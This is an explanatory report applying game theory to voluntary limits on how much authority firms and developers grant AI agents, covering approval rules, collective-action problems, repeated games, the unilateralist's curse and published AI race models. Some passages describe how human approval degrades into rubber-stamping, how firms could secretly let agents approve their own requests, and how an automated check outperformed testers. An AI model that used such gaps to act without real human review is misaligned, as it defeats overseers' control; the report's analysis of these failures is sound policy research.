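# Unilateral defection and the stability of voluntary limits on AI authority

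## What is a limit on AI authority, and what counts as breaking it?

AI authority is what an AI system may decide or do without a human approving it first. Companies, armed forces and governments choose how much of it to grant, and many withhold some. A voluntary limit is a cap on this authority that an actor accepts without being legally required to. Under such a limit, somebody has to read and approve what the system proposes, so a rival that drops its own limit may pull ahead. Economists and philosophers studied the same problem long before AI, in cases such as pollution and working hours.

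Alder and Birch are two hypothetical online retailers that compete with each other. Both use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to order stock and maintain the code behind their websites. At both firms, an agent needs an employee's approval before it spends money or changes a live system, meaning one that customers are using. It may do anything else alone, such as comparing suppliers or drafting code. If Birch then lets its agents place orders under $10,000 without approval, it has delegated, meaning it has given an AI system authority that a person held before. If the two firms had agreed to require approval, and Alder still does, Birch has also defected, which means delegating more than a limit allows while others keep to it.

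Authority is different from autonomy. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it carries them out. Alder's agent could work unsupervised for nine hours and still have no authority to buy envelopes. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), drawing on earlier work about AI delegation, treats delegation as more than splitting up tasks, because responsibility and accountability move along with the authority. That seems doubtful for firms today. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that managers stay responsible for their decisions even when a vendor's model shaped the recommendations they received. If a Birch agent orders too many garden chairs, a person at Birch will have to explain the order.

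### Authority, capability and pace

Limits on authority differ from limits on capability, which restrict what an AI system is able to do, and from limits on pace, which restrict how fast capability grows. Alder could license the most capable model on the market and require a person to sign off on everything it does, while Birch could run an older, weaker model and let it spend company money without approval.

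Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that these developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. This limit on pace does not determine which decisions a finished model may make.

In AI research, a limit on authority can also be a limit on pace. Developers use their models to help build the next ones, which could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. A rule against using a new model to build its successor restricts what the model may do, and is stricter than an approval rule because no one can lift it by signing off. It also slows progress, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model for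 such work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of this kind in a forecasting group's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

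### Policies, promises and laws

Alder's approval rule could be its own policy, a promise it exchanged with Birch, or a law that binds them both.

An actor can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. It says the policy will evolve, and it revised the text in February 2026. That month, Firstpost reported in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) that the company was stepping away from a commitment to pause development when safety lagged behind. Because Anthropic's rivals had not signed the policy, they could not complain that it had broken an agreement.

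A mutual promise adds other parties who expect something in return. One example is the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord deals more with how companies supervise their AI than with what the AI may do, but it is a mutual promise because each company commits itself alongside its competitors. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

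The same restraint can move from one form to another. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, then lists voluntary, unilateral steps that Anthropic is taking towards them.

A law adds an enforcer. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells John Stuart Mill's 1848 argument for why that can matter. Suppose all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day instead of a ten-hour one. Each worker would still do better to work the tenth hour, provided most others stop at nine. So the workers can only get their shorter day if the state makes the longer one illegal. A worker tempted by the tenth hour then has to consider the penalty and the chance of getting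 caught.

A firm that breaks its own policy or a promise to a competitor faces no such penalty from the state. It needs its own reasons to keep the limit, which may include how its customers, staff or rivals would react if it stopped. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party keeps it out of its own interest, without an outside enforcer. Unlike most domestic laws, policies and promises must be self-enforcing to last. This report treats a treaty between two states on military AI as a mutual promise, whatever its standing in international law, because the states have no police above them to enforce it.

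### Formal and real authority

So far "authority" has meant the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They argue that a boss can keep the right to decide while someone else makes the decisions.

In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) have to settle on a project. The agent investigates the options and learns what they are worth with probability *e*. The principal investigates too, at some cost to herself, and learns what they are worth with probability *E*. If she finds out, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she does not and the agent does, her best move is to approve whatever the agent proposes, because a blind choice of her own could turn out far worse. The agent's favourite is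 worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the agent in effect makes the decision, although the principal could have overruled it at any time.

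Anything that lowers *E* shifts real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes, because a boss with too many matters to decide, or too little time for one, learns less about each. Suppose Alder's supervisor can study one request in ten, and the AI agent always knows what it is proposing. The agent then decides nine requests out of ten. The supervisor still signs every order and nobody at Alder has broken a rule, but the limit has mostly failed. Approving requests she has not studied is sensible given what she knows, so a memo urging her to take more care will not help much unless she also receives fewer requests.

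Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory applies poorly to AI. One of their main reasons for delegating is that a person works harder when he has a real say, but software presumably doesn't need that motivation. The part about overload applies strongly, since an AI agent can produce proposals much faster than a person can read them.

Park extends the idea in two ways. First, an AI system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even where managers approve everything. Second, the company that sold the system has already shaped its recommendations through training that the customer cannot inspect or change. Park calls this "stacked delegation". Alder may believe it has kept authority from its agent when its supplier holds some of the real authority.

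Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often people approve requests for permission from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Users approved 97% of the requests, but most were probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they checked. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

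This result should be discounted a little, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, and because Anthropic published the numbers to justify removing the approval requests. But an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and real developers would have to be far more careful than the testers to match it. This weakens the case for approval rules as such. Where human approval has become a reflex, handing it to a machine may be no less safe and may even be safer.

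People seem to keep more control over larger choices. The same Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked wrong. These users may supervise more while approving less, so a high or low number of approvals is poor evidence of who is in charge.

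### Open defection, secret defection and erosion

Birch can drop its limit publicly by announcing that its agents may now spend without approval. Anthropic was similarly open about changing Claude Code so that, from 14 August 2026, an automated check approved actions by default instead of the user in new sessions on several of its plans. That was delegation but not defection, because Anthropic had no agreement with anyone to keep users approving actions.

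Birch can also cheat by keeping the rule in its staff handbook while giving its agents a login that lets them approve their own requests. From outside, Alder can see only that Birch has become faster.

The limit can also wear away without anyone deciding to end it. The approval threshold rises from $100 to $1,000 after a busy Christmas, or a tired engineer clicks "don't ask again". Anthropic found this pattern in its users' settings. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything.

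These differences affect how Alder can respond. It can answer an open defection the next morning. It has to discover a secret defection first, and it may suspect Birch wrongly and drop its own limit for nothing. Erosion has no clear date for Alder to respond to, and Birch's managers may honestly believe that they are keeping their word. Whether they are depends on how the two firms wrote the limit. If it requires a signature on every order, Birch can comply while its agents decide almost everything. Birch would be breaking a limit that required a person to understand every order, but it is hard to see how anyone would check that.

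### Restraint as a collective-action problem

Suppose both retailers fear the same disaster: an agent at one of them makes a mistake so bad that customers stop trusting either. Each would then rather both kept their approval rules than neither did, but either might still drop its own. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for the common good unless someone coerces them or rewards each of them separately for doing so, even if they all agree on what the common good is and how to reach it. Each member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and each enjoys the result whether or not they contributed. This is a collective-action problem, and a member who benefits without contributing is a free rider.

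Olson made an exception for small groups, which matters here because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A small group may manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for it, and its largest members tend to contribute more than their share. David Hume had the same intuition two centuries earlier. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that his own failure would end the project, but a thousand people cannot. However, a single defection also does more damage in a small group. One defector among two retailers, or six AI companies, can undo most of what the others' restraint was protecting, whereas one polluter among millions does little harm.

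Some collective-action problems are much milder than others. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) contrasts coordination problems, such as settling on a common technical platform, with competitive races. Once actors in a coordination problem agree on a choice, their interests mostly align, whereas an actor in a race can gain by working against the others.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for the harder case. Birch's manager might reason that if Alder keeps its approvals, Birch will win customers by dropping its own, and that if Alder drops them, Birch will lose customers unless it follows. Dropping approvals is then a dominant strategy, the best choice for an actor whatever the others do. Alder's manager reasons the same way, and both firms drop their limits. Neither firm gains by bringing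 back approvals alone, because it would lose business to the other. A set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice is called an equilibrium. Yet both firms would have been better off if both had kept their limits. A situation with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Real firms are in a prisoner's dilemma only if their gains and losses fall in that order. If unapproved agents cost Birch more in botched orders than they gain it in speed, Birch is better off keeping the approvals. And if the firms will compete for years, Alder can threaten to drop its limit as soon as Birch does, which may be enough to stop Birch from dropping its own. The threat won't work if Birch can make a decisive gain, an advantage so large that it ends the contest and rivals cannot retaliate later. Two retailers are unlikely to face that situation, but armies and developers that expect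 recursive self-improvement might. The question is whether restraint can survive when one actor gains by dropping it, and whether anything can still hold that actor back if it only needs to win once.

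## When is shared restraint an equilibrium?

Shared restraint between Alder and Birch is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by being the only one to drop its approval rule. The small game below shows when that is true. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what real firms gain from AI agents.

Each firm either restrains, by keeping human approvals, or delegates. A firm that delegates alone gains *a* in extra business, and a firm that restrains alone loses *b*. The two amounts can differ, since some of Birch's new customers may come from a third shop. Each firm that delegates also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both firms *D*, which lowers each firm's expected payoff by *pD*. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each has an expected loss of 2*pD*. In each cell below, Alder's payoff comes first.

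| | Birch restrains | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 0, 0 | −*b* − *pD*, *a* − *pD* |
| Alder delegates | *a* − *pD*, −*b* − *pD* | −2*pD*, −2*pD* |

Suppose Alder expects Birch to restrain. Alder gets 0 by restraining and *a* − *pD* by delegating, so it delegates if *a* is greater than *pD*. If Alder instead expects Birch to delegate, it gets −*b* − *pD* by restraining and −2*pD* by delegating, so it delegates if *b* is greater than *pD*. In both cases, Alder weighs what it would gain or save by delegating against the extra danger to itself. It has no selfish reason to count the equal danger to Birch, so two sensible firms can end up with −2*pD* each when they could have had 0.

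Each comparison can go either way, which makes four cases. Here they are with *pD* = 5.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Lone delegator gets | Lone restrainer gets | Each gets if both delegate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 10 | 3 | −15 | −10 | Both delegate |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 10 | −2 | −15 | −10 | Both restrain, or both delegate |
| Chicken | 8 | 2 | 3 | −7 | −10 | One delegates, the other restrains |
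| Restraint dominant | 3 | 2 | −2 | −7 | −10 | Both restrain |

### What each case needs

In the prisoner's dilemma, where delegating is a dominant strategy, a promise alone changes nothing, so the firms need enforcement. A penalty of more than 3 for delegating would make it unprofitable to delegate first, but it would take a penalty of more than 5 to stop Alder from following once Birch had delegated. With a penalty of 4, for example, restraint would hold only as long as each firm trusted the other to hold back.

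Shared restraint is an equilibrium in a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the story to explain why states that all want peace may still arm. Each state would rather disarm with the others than be the only one armed, but its worst outcome is to be the only one disarmed.

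Alder needs a lot of assurance in this case. Let *x* be the probability that Birch restrains. Restraining gives Alder −15(1 − *x*) on average, and delegating gives −2*x* − 10(1 − *x*). Restraining is better only if *x* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch will keep its word, Alder should delegate, even though it would prefer that both restrained. Game theorists call delegating the risk-dominant choice here because it has the higher average payoff for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or delegate.

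Doubts of this kind can reinforce themselves. Jervis points out that a hunter who voices suspicion gives the others more reason to leave their posts. People may also fail to notice that restraint is an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

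With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, the firms are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Birch gains by delegating if Alder restrains, but if Birch has already delegated, Alder does better to restrain than to delegate too and double the danger. The firms therefore need a rule about who yields. They might take turns, or let the firm with the better safety record delegate. Without a rule, if each chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for each to delegate half the time, so both delegate in a quarter of cases. Such a rule still doesn't produce shared restraint, because one firm delegates. For both to restrain, they would need a penalty or a credible threat, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

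Where restraint is dominant, the firms need only an accurate view of their own interests. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls such cases harmony and relays advice to check whether anyone stood to gain by defecting before crediting the parties with overcoming temptation. A limit that has lasted for years may have lasted because no one wanted to break it, in which case it is poor evidence that a similar limit could survive a real temptation.

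An actor can sometimes move itself from one case to another. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to *b*, did the most to keep states from cooperating. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme believed the country had a large enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead. In the game, cutting *b* from 10 to 2 turns a stag hunt into a case where restraint is dominant. The same cut turns a prisoner's dilemma only into chicken, because a firm that can survive being cheated may still want to cheat.

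*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence and has a similar fourfold division. In the model, states pause out of self-interest if they think losing control would be harmful enough.

### Playing the prisoner's dilemma again and again

Alder and Birch will still be competitors next month, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each firm shows restraint until it catches the other delegating, then delegates forever. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

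By convention, *T* is the temptation to cheat, *R* is the reward for mutual restraint and *P* is the punishment when both firms delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *T* = 3, *R* = 0 and *P* = −10. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with this one. A low δ can mean that the firm is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Let *k* be the number of rounds a firm can cheat before its rival notices.

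A firm that restrains forever gets *R* in every round, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in every round after that, which adds up to

[*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k* *P*]/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − δ^*k*(*T* − *P*), or

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 3/13, or about 0.23. If each firm notices cheating after one round, restraint can hold as long as δ is at least 0.23. If detection takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.69, and if it takes twelve, 0.88. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives an equivalent condition for two states in continuous time and notes that there would be no enforcement problem if states could detect and answer cheating instantly. The condition does not establish how quickly anyone could detect secret delegation in practice.

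Ordinary impatience does not look like the main threat here. If a round is a month and a firm's δ is 0.99, the grim trigger would deter the firm from cheating even if the cheating stayed hidden for ten years. This result depends heavily on how much the firms lose when both delegate. If each lost only 1 a month instead of 10, and the gain from cheating were still 3, restraint would hold only if cheating were detected within 28 months.

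The same mechanism lets companies keep prices high without making a deal, and most of the work on it comes from economists who want to prevent that. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) show in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that two identical firms can sustain a high price if δ is at least 1/2. With *n* firms the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.83 for six. The threshold rises because each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks as *n* grows, while a cheater can still briefly capture the whole market. It's unclear whether limits on AI authority would follow the same pattern. In a larger group, a lone delegator has more rivals to take business from, but a collapse of restraint would also be more dangerous, because every extra firm that delegates adds its own *pD*.

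New competitors more clearly threaten shared restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that a firm has less to lose from retaliation if a newcomer is likely to wipe out its profits anyway. Alder and Birch would have less reason to keep their limit if they expected a third retailer to open next year with agents that need no approval.

The injured firm must also be willing to retaliate. It may hesitate to do so by delegating authority to AI, because that raises the danger to itself as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder would still retaliate, since it gets −10 by delegating and −15 by continuing to restrain alone. In chicken, it would get −10 by retaliating and −7 by tolerating Birch's cheating, so Birch may not believe the threat. Oye adds that repetition can make chicken worse, because each driver may refuse to swerve now to get a reputation for never swerving.

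Under a grim trigger, if Alder wrongly concludes that Birch has cheated, both firms permanently lose 10 a month. The best known of the more forgiving policies is Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), later work suggests that Tit for Tat's success was partly due to how Axelrod set up the tournaments.

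Even when δ is high enough, restraint is only one of many equilibria. If each firm expects the other to delegate in every round, neither gains by restraining, however patient they both are. A high δ therefore makes lasting restraint possible but does not ensure that the firms will coordinate on it.

### When cheating can win outright

Now let Alder and Birch be frontier developers that have agreed not to let AI systems run AI research without human approval. Birch considers breaking the agreement in secret. With probability *q*, one round of cheating gives it a decisive gain worth *W* in total, starting in the next round. Otherwise Alder finds out after that round and both delegate from then on. Cheating pays if

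*T* + δ[*qW* + (1 − *q*)*P*/(1 − δ)] > *R*/(1 − δ).

If δ = 0.9 and *W* = 200, with the other payoffs as before, mutual delegation forever is worth −10/0.1 = −100. The condition becomes 3 + 0.9[200*q* − 100(1 − *q*)] > 0, which simplifies to 270*q* > 87, so restraint fails when *q* is above about 0.32. If cheating gave Birch no chance of winning, it would be worth −87, and restraint would be the better choice.

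Slow detection now undermines restraint much more, because every undetected round gives Birch another chance to win. If Alder takes four rounds to notice, cheating is worthwhile for Birch with only about a 7% chance of winning in each round, or roughly one in four over all four rounds.

Patience also stops helping to deter defection if the benefits of winning last forever. In the ordinary repeated game, a firm that cares more about the future is easier to deter, but here it also values those lasting benefits more. A *W* of 200 at δ = 0.9 is equivalent to winning 20 in every round. If that 20 stays fixed and δ rises to 0.99, *W* becomes 2,000, while the threshold for *q* only moves from 0.32 to 0.33. Making the prize smaller has a larger effect. If *W* were 100 with δ still at 0.9, Birch would need a 48% chance of winning, up from 32%, to gain from defecting.

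Threats of retaliation deter less here because they can only be carried out in later rounds, and if Birch wins, Alder has no later round in which to retaliate. Oye makes a similar distinction between military budgets and surprise attacks. Two states that set their budgets every year can keep responding to each other, and each year's choice is much like the last. When attackers have the advantage, a surprise attack changes what the victim can do afterwards, so it has many of the features of a game played once.

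Restraint could also break down before the decisive moment. If two players know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since there is no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that this can happen even if the players don't know which round is final, as long as both can work out a point after which future punishment becomes too unlikely to outweigh the immediate gain. Developers who agreed that one of them would probably win outright in 2028 might have trouble keeping a limit in 2027.

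Real people do not seem to reason backwards this strictly. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect throughout, although backward induction implies they should have. This is mildly encouraging for two firms that meet every month, but less so where a single defection could decide the outcome, because the players would have no chance to repair their relationship.

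The prospect of a decisive gain also frightens actors that don't want to win. If Birch's victory would put Alder out of business, or one state's victory would leave another at its mercy, *b* becomes very large. An actor that would gladly have held back may then delegate early because coming second would do it too much harm.

### When actors disagree about the danger

So far both firms have known the true values of *a*, *b*, *p* and *D*. In reality they would have to estimate them, and the danger is much harder to estimate than the sales. Suppose *a* is 3 and *pD* is really 5, so that delegating alone would be a mistake. If Birch's managers put *pD* at 2, they will delegate anyway, in good faith.

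Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such mistakes become more likely as the number of actors grows. In their model, every actor wants what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action that affects them all. Each makes an independent estimate of whether the action would do good. If it would really do harm and each actor has a probability *m* of wrongly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

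1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*,

where *N* is the number of actors. For ten actors who each have a 10% chance of misjudging, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. For six it is 47%. In effect, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. The curse is a relative of the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who wins is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Nobody in this story is selfish, so penalties designed for cheats may not help much. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threshold can be rewritten as (*a* − *pD*)/(*a* + *pD*). With *a* = 8 and *pD* = 5 it is 0.23, as before. A firm that believes *pD* is only 1 calculates a threshold of 0.78. The threat that everyone will delegate deters this firm less, because it expects less harm from that outcome.

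Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, because if nobody else has acted, they are probably the ones who are wrong. In one version of the model, where a typical error has size 1, an actor should act on any estimate above zero if alone, but wait for an estimate of 0.54 if there are two actors and 1 if there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasizes this kind of adjustment and argues that the unilateralist's curse does not afflict every kind of agent. But the adjustment requires each actor to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually make it.

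A majority vote is simpler and, in theory, extremely effective. If ten actors vote and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to go ahead is about one in 7,000. But if all ten rely on the same faulty safety test, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and voting won't prevent the mistake. A vote also restrains only those who are prepared to lose it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a climate-altering project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result.

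The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent, because any one party can block it. In Norse myth, Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed. A single developer could likewise block a limit on AI authority that took effect only once every developer had signed.

People who ignored the majority have done a lot of good, which is the obvious objection to a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that such successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse”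 Is Mostly Good* treats their admission about the historical record as a serious weakness. This is a fair criticism of any general rule against acting alone, but it is less persuasive when the action might cause an irreversible disaster, because later successes would not make up for it.

### What the simple game leaves out

Two retailers with faster ordering might both save money, but in the game, delegation has no benefit when both firms do it. If each firm instead gains *m* when both delegate, each gets *m* − 2*pD*. With *pD* = 5, both firms would rather have no limit whenever *m* is above 10. Oye calls this deadlock, and warns that people often mistake it for a failure to cooperate. In the game played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round on its own was a deadlock, and mutual caution became the better choice overall only once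 the accumulated risk from unsafe play could exceed about 13%.

The two firms in the model are also identical. A leader with a comfortable margin may have little to gain by delegating more, while a firm that is behind may see delegation as the only way to catch up. Restraint could then be the dominant strategy for the leader and delegation the dominant strategy for its rival.

Delegation is also a matter of degree, so a limit can erode gradually, and the firms may sincerely disagree about whether either has broken it, as the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as a breach of détente. Even if Alder is sure Birch has cheated, it may struggle to respond. Oye notes that weapons suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has held back, and a firm that has reorganised around AI agents may find it equally hard to restore the approvals.

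The game also offers only one limit to accept or reject, so it leaves out the hardest part of many negotiations, which is agreeing on the terms. Real firms would have to choose among many limits, and a firm whose agents mostly write code would prefer a strict rule on purchasing to a strict rule on software. Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states starts with a bargaining problem like this, and that caring about the future makes it worse, because the longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. A lopsided deal is also harder to enforce, since the side that did badly has more reason to break it.

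Finally, the model assumes that the payoffs never change and that the firms carry on as before even after a disaster. Neither assumption fits AI very well. As models improve, *a* may grow because agents can do more valuable work unsupervised, while *p* may fall because agents make fewer mistakes or rise because their mistakes are harder to catch. Two firms could agree on a limit while restraint is dominant and be in a prisoner's dilemma a year later, even if neither firm's goals have changed.

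## What do published models of AI competition find?

The payoffs in the Alder and Birch game were examples. Economists and AI researchers have built models that derive such payoffs from what the actors compete for and how the danger arises. Most of these models are about speed or spending on safety, not approval rules. They apply to AI authority when delegating more speeds up the work, for example when a developer lets AI systems run its research unsupervised.

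### Races for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

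A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains it ε*se*/*μ*. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it costs ε/*n*. The two balance at

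*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless.

The table gives the probability of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. With these values, teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
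|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose complete safety without losing the race only when the runner-up is far behind.

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, but adding teams does not always raise it. If each team knows only its own capability, *μ* is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

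Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also study a race in which being first to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worth a great deal. AGI means AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects achieving AGI to harm it more than help it.

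This can be rational if a catastrophe also hits the firms that stayed out. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and otherwise earns the winner 10. Winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and losing to a rival is worth −8. With these numbers the firms are in a stag hunt. A firm that is sure somebody will build AGI would rather do it itself, but it would stop if it expected every rival to stop, because the payoff would then be 0 instead of −2.

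Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the same critical number, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because some of the money goes to safety, but with more firms it raises the risk. The researchers also say that a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to go slower itself, according to an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach. This supports unilateral limits, provided that rivals believe them, which they may not if the company can rewrite its own policy.

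*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. This happens only when the winner's prize is large and later firms get little. In the same model, verifying what rivals are doing slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one firm may be about to break away, less stable.

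### Automation without a finish line

Firms can also delegate too much when there is no prize for coming first. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models *N* identical firms that each choose what share of their tasks to hand from workers to AI. Automating a task saves the firm *v* but removes a worker's wage, part of which the worker would have spent on the products of all *N* firms. If the lost spending is *ℓ*, the automating firm bears only *ℓ*/*N* of it and its rivals bear the rest.

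As a firm automates more of its tasks, the remaining ones get harder to automate, at a rate *k*. Each firm therefore automates a share (*v* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, although all firms would earn more if each stopped at (*v* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Automation by other firms lowers a firm's profit but does not change its best choice, so automating the larger share is a dominant strategy.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, seven firms pay a wage of 1 per task, and AI does the same task for 0.30. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the firms' products. With *k* = 1, *v* is 0.70 and *ℓ* is 0.35. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would be best off if each automated 35%. By automating too much, the firms lose roughly three quarters of the extra profit that automation could have brought them.

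Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine six remedies, and only a tax on each automated task removes the whole excess. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

| Remedy | Does it work? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Yes | A tax of 0.30 per task brings automation down to 35% |
| Retraining | Partly | If workers recover 65% of lost income, the excess halves, from 30 points to 15 |
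| Worker shares in profits | Partly | Even if workers receive all the profits, firms automate 61% |
| Bargaining between firms | Partly | If four firms agree, they automate 50%, and the other three still automate 65% |
| Universal basic income | No | It adds the same amount to demand however much a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | No | Taking a fixed share of profit does not change which choice is most profitable |

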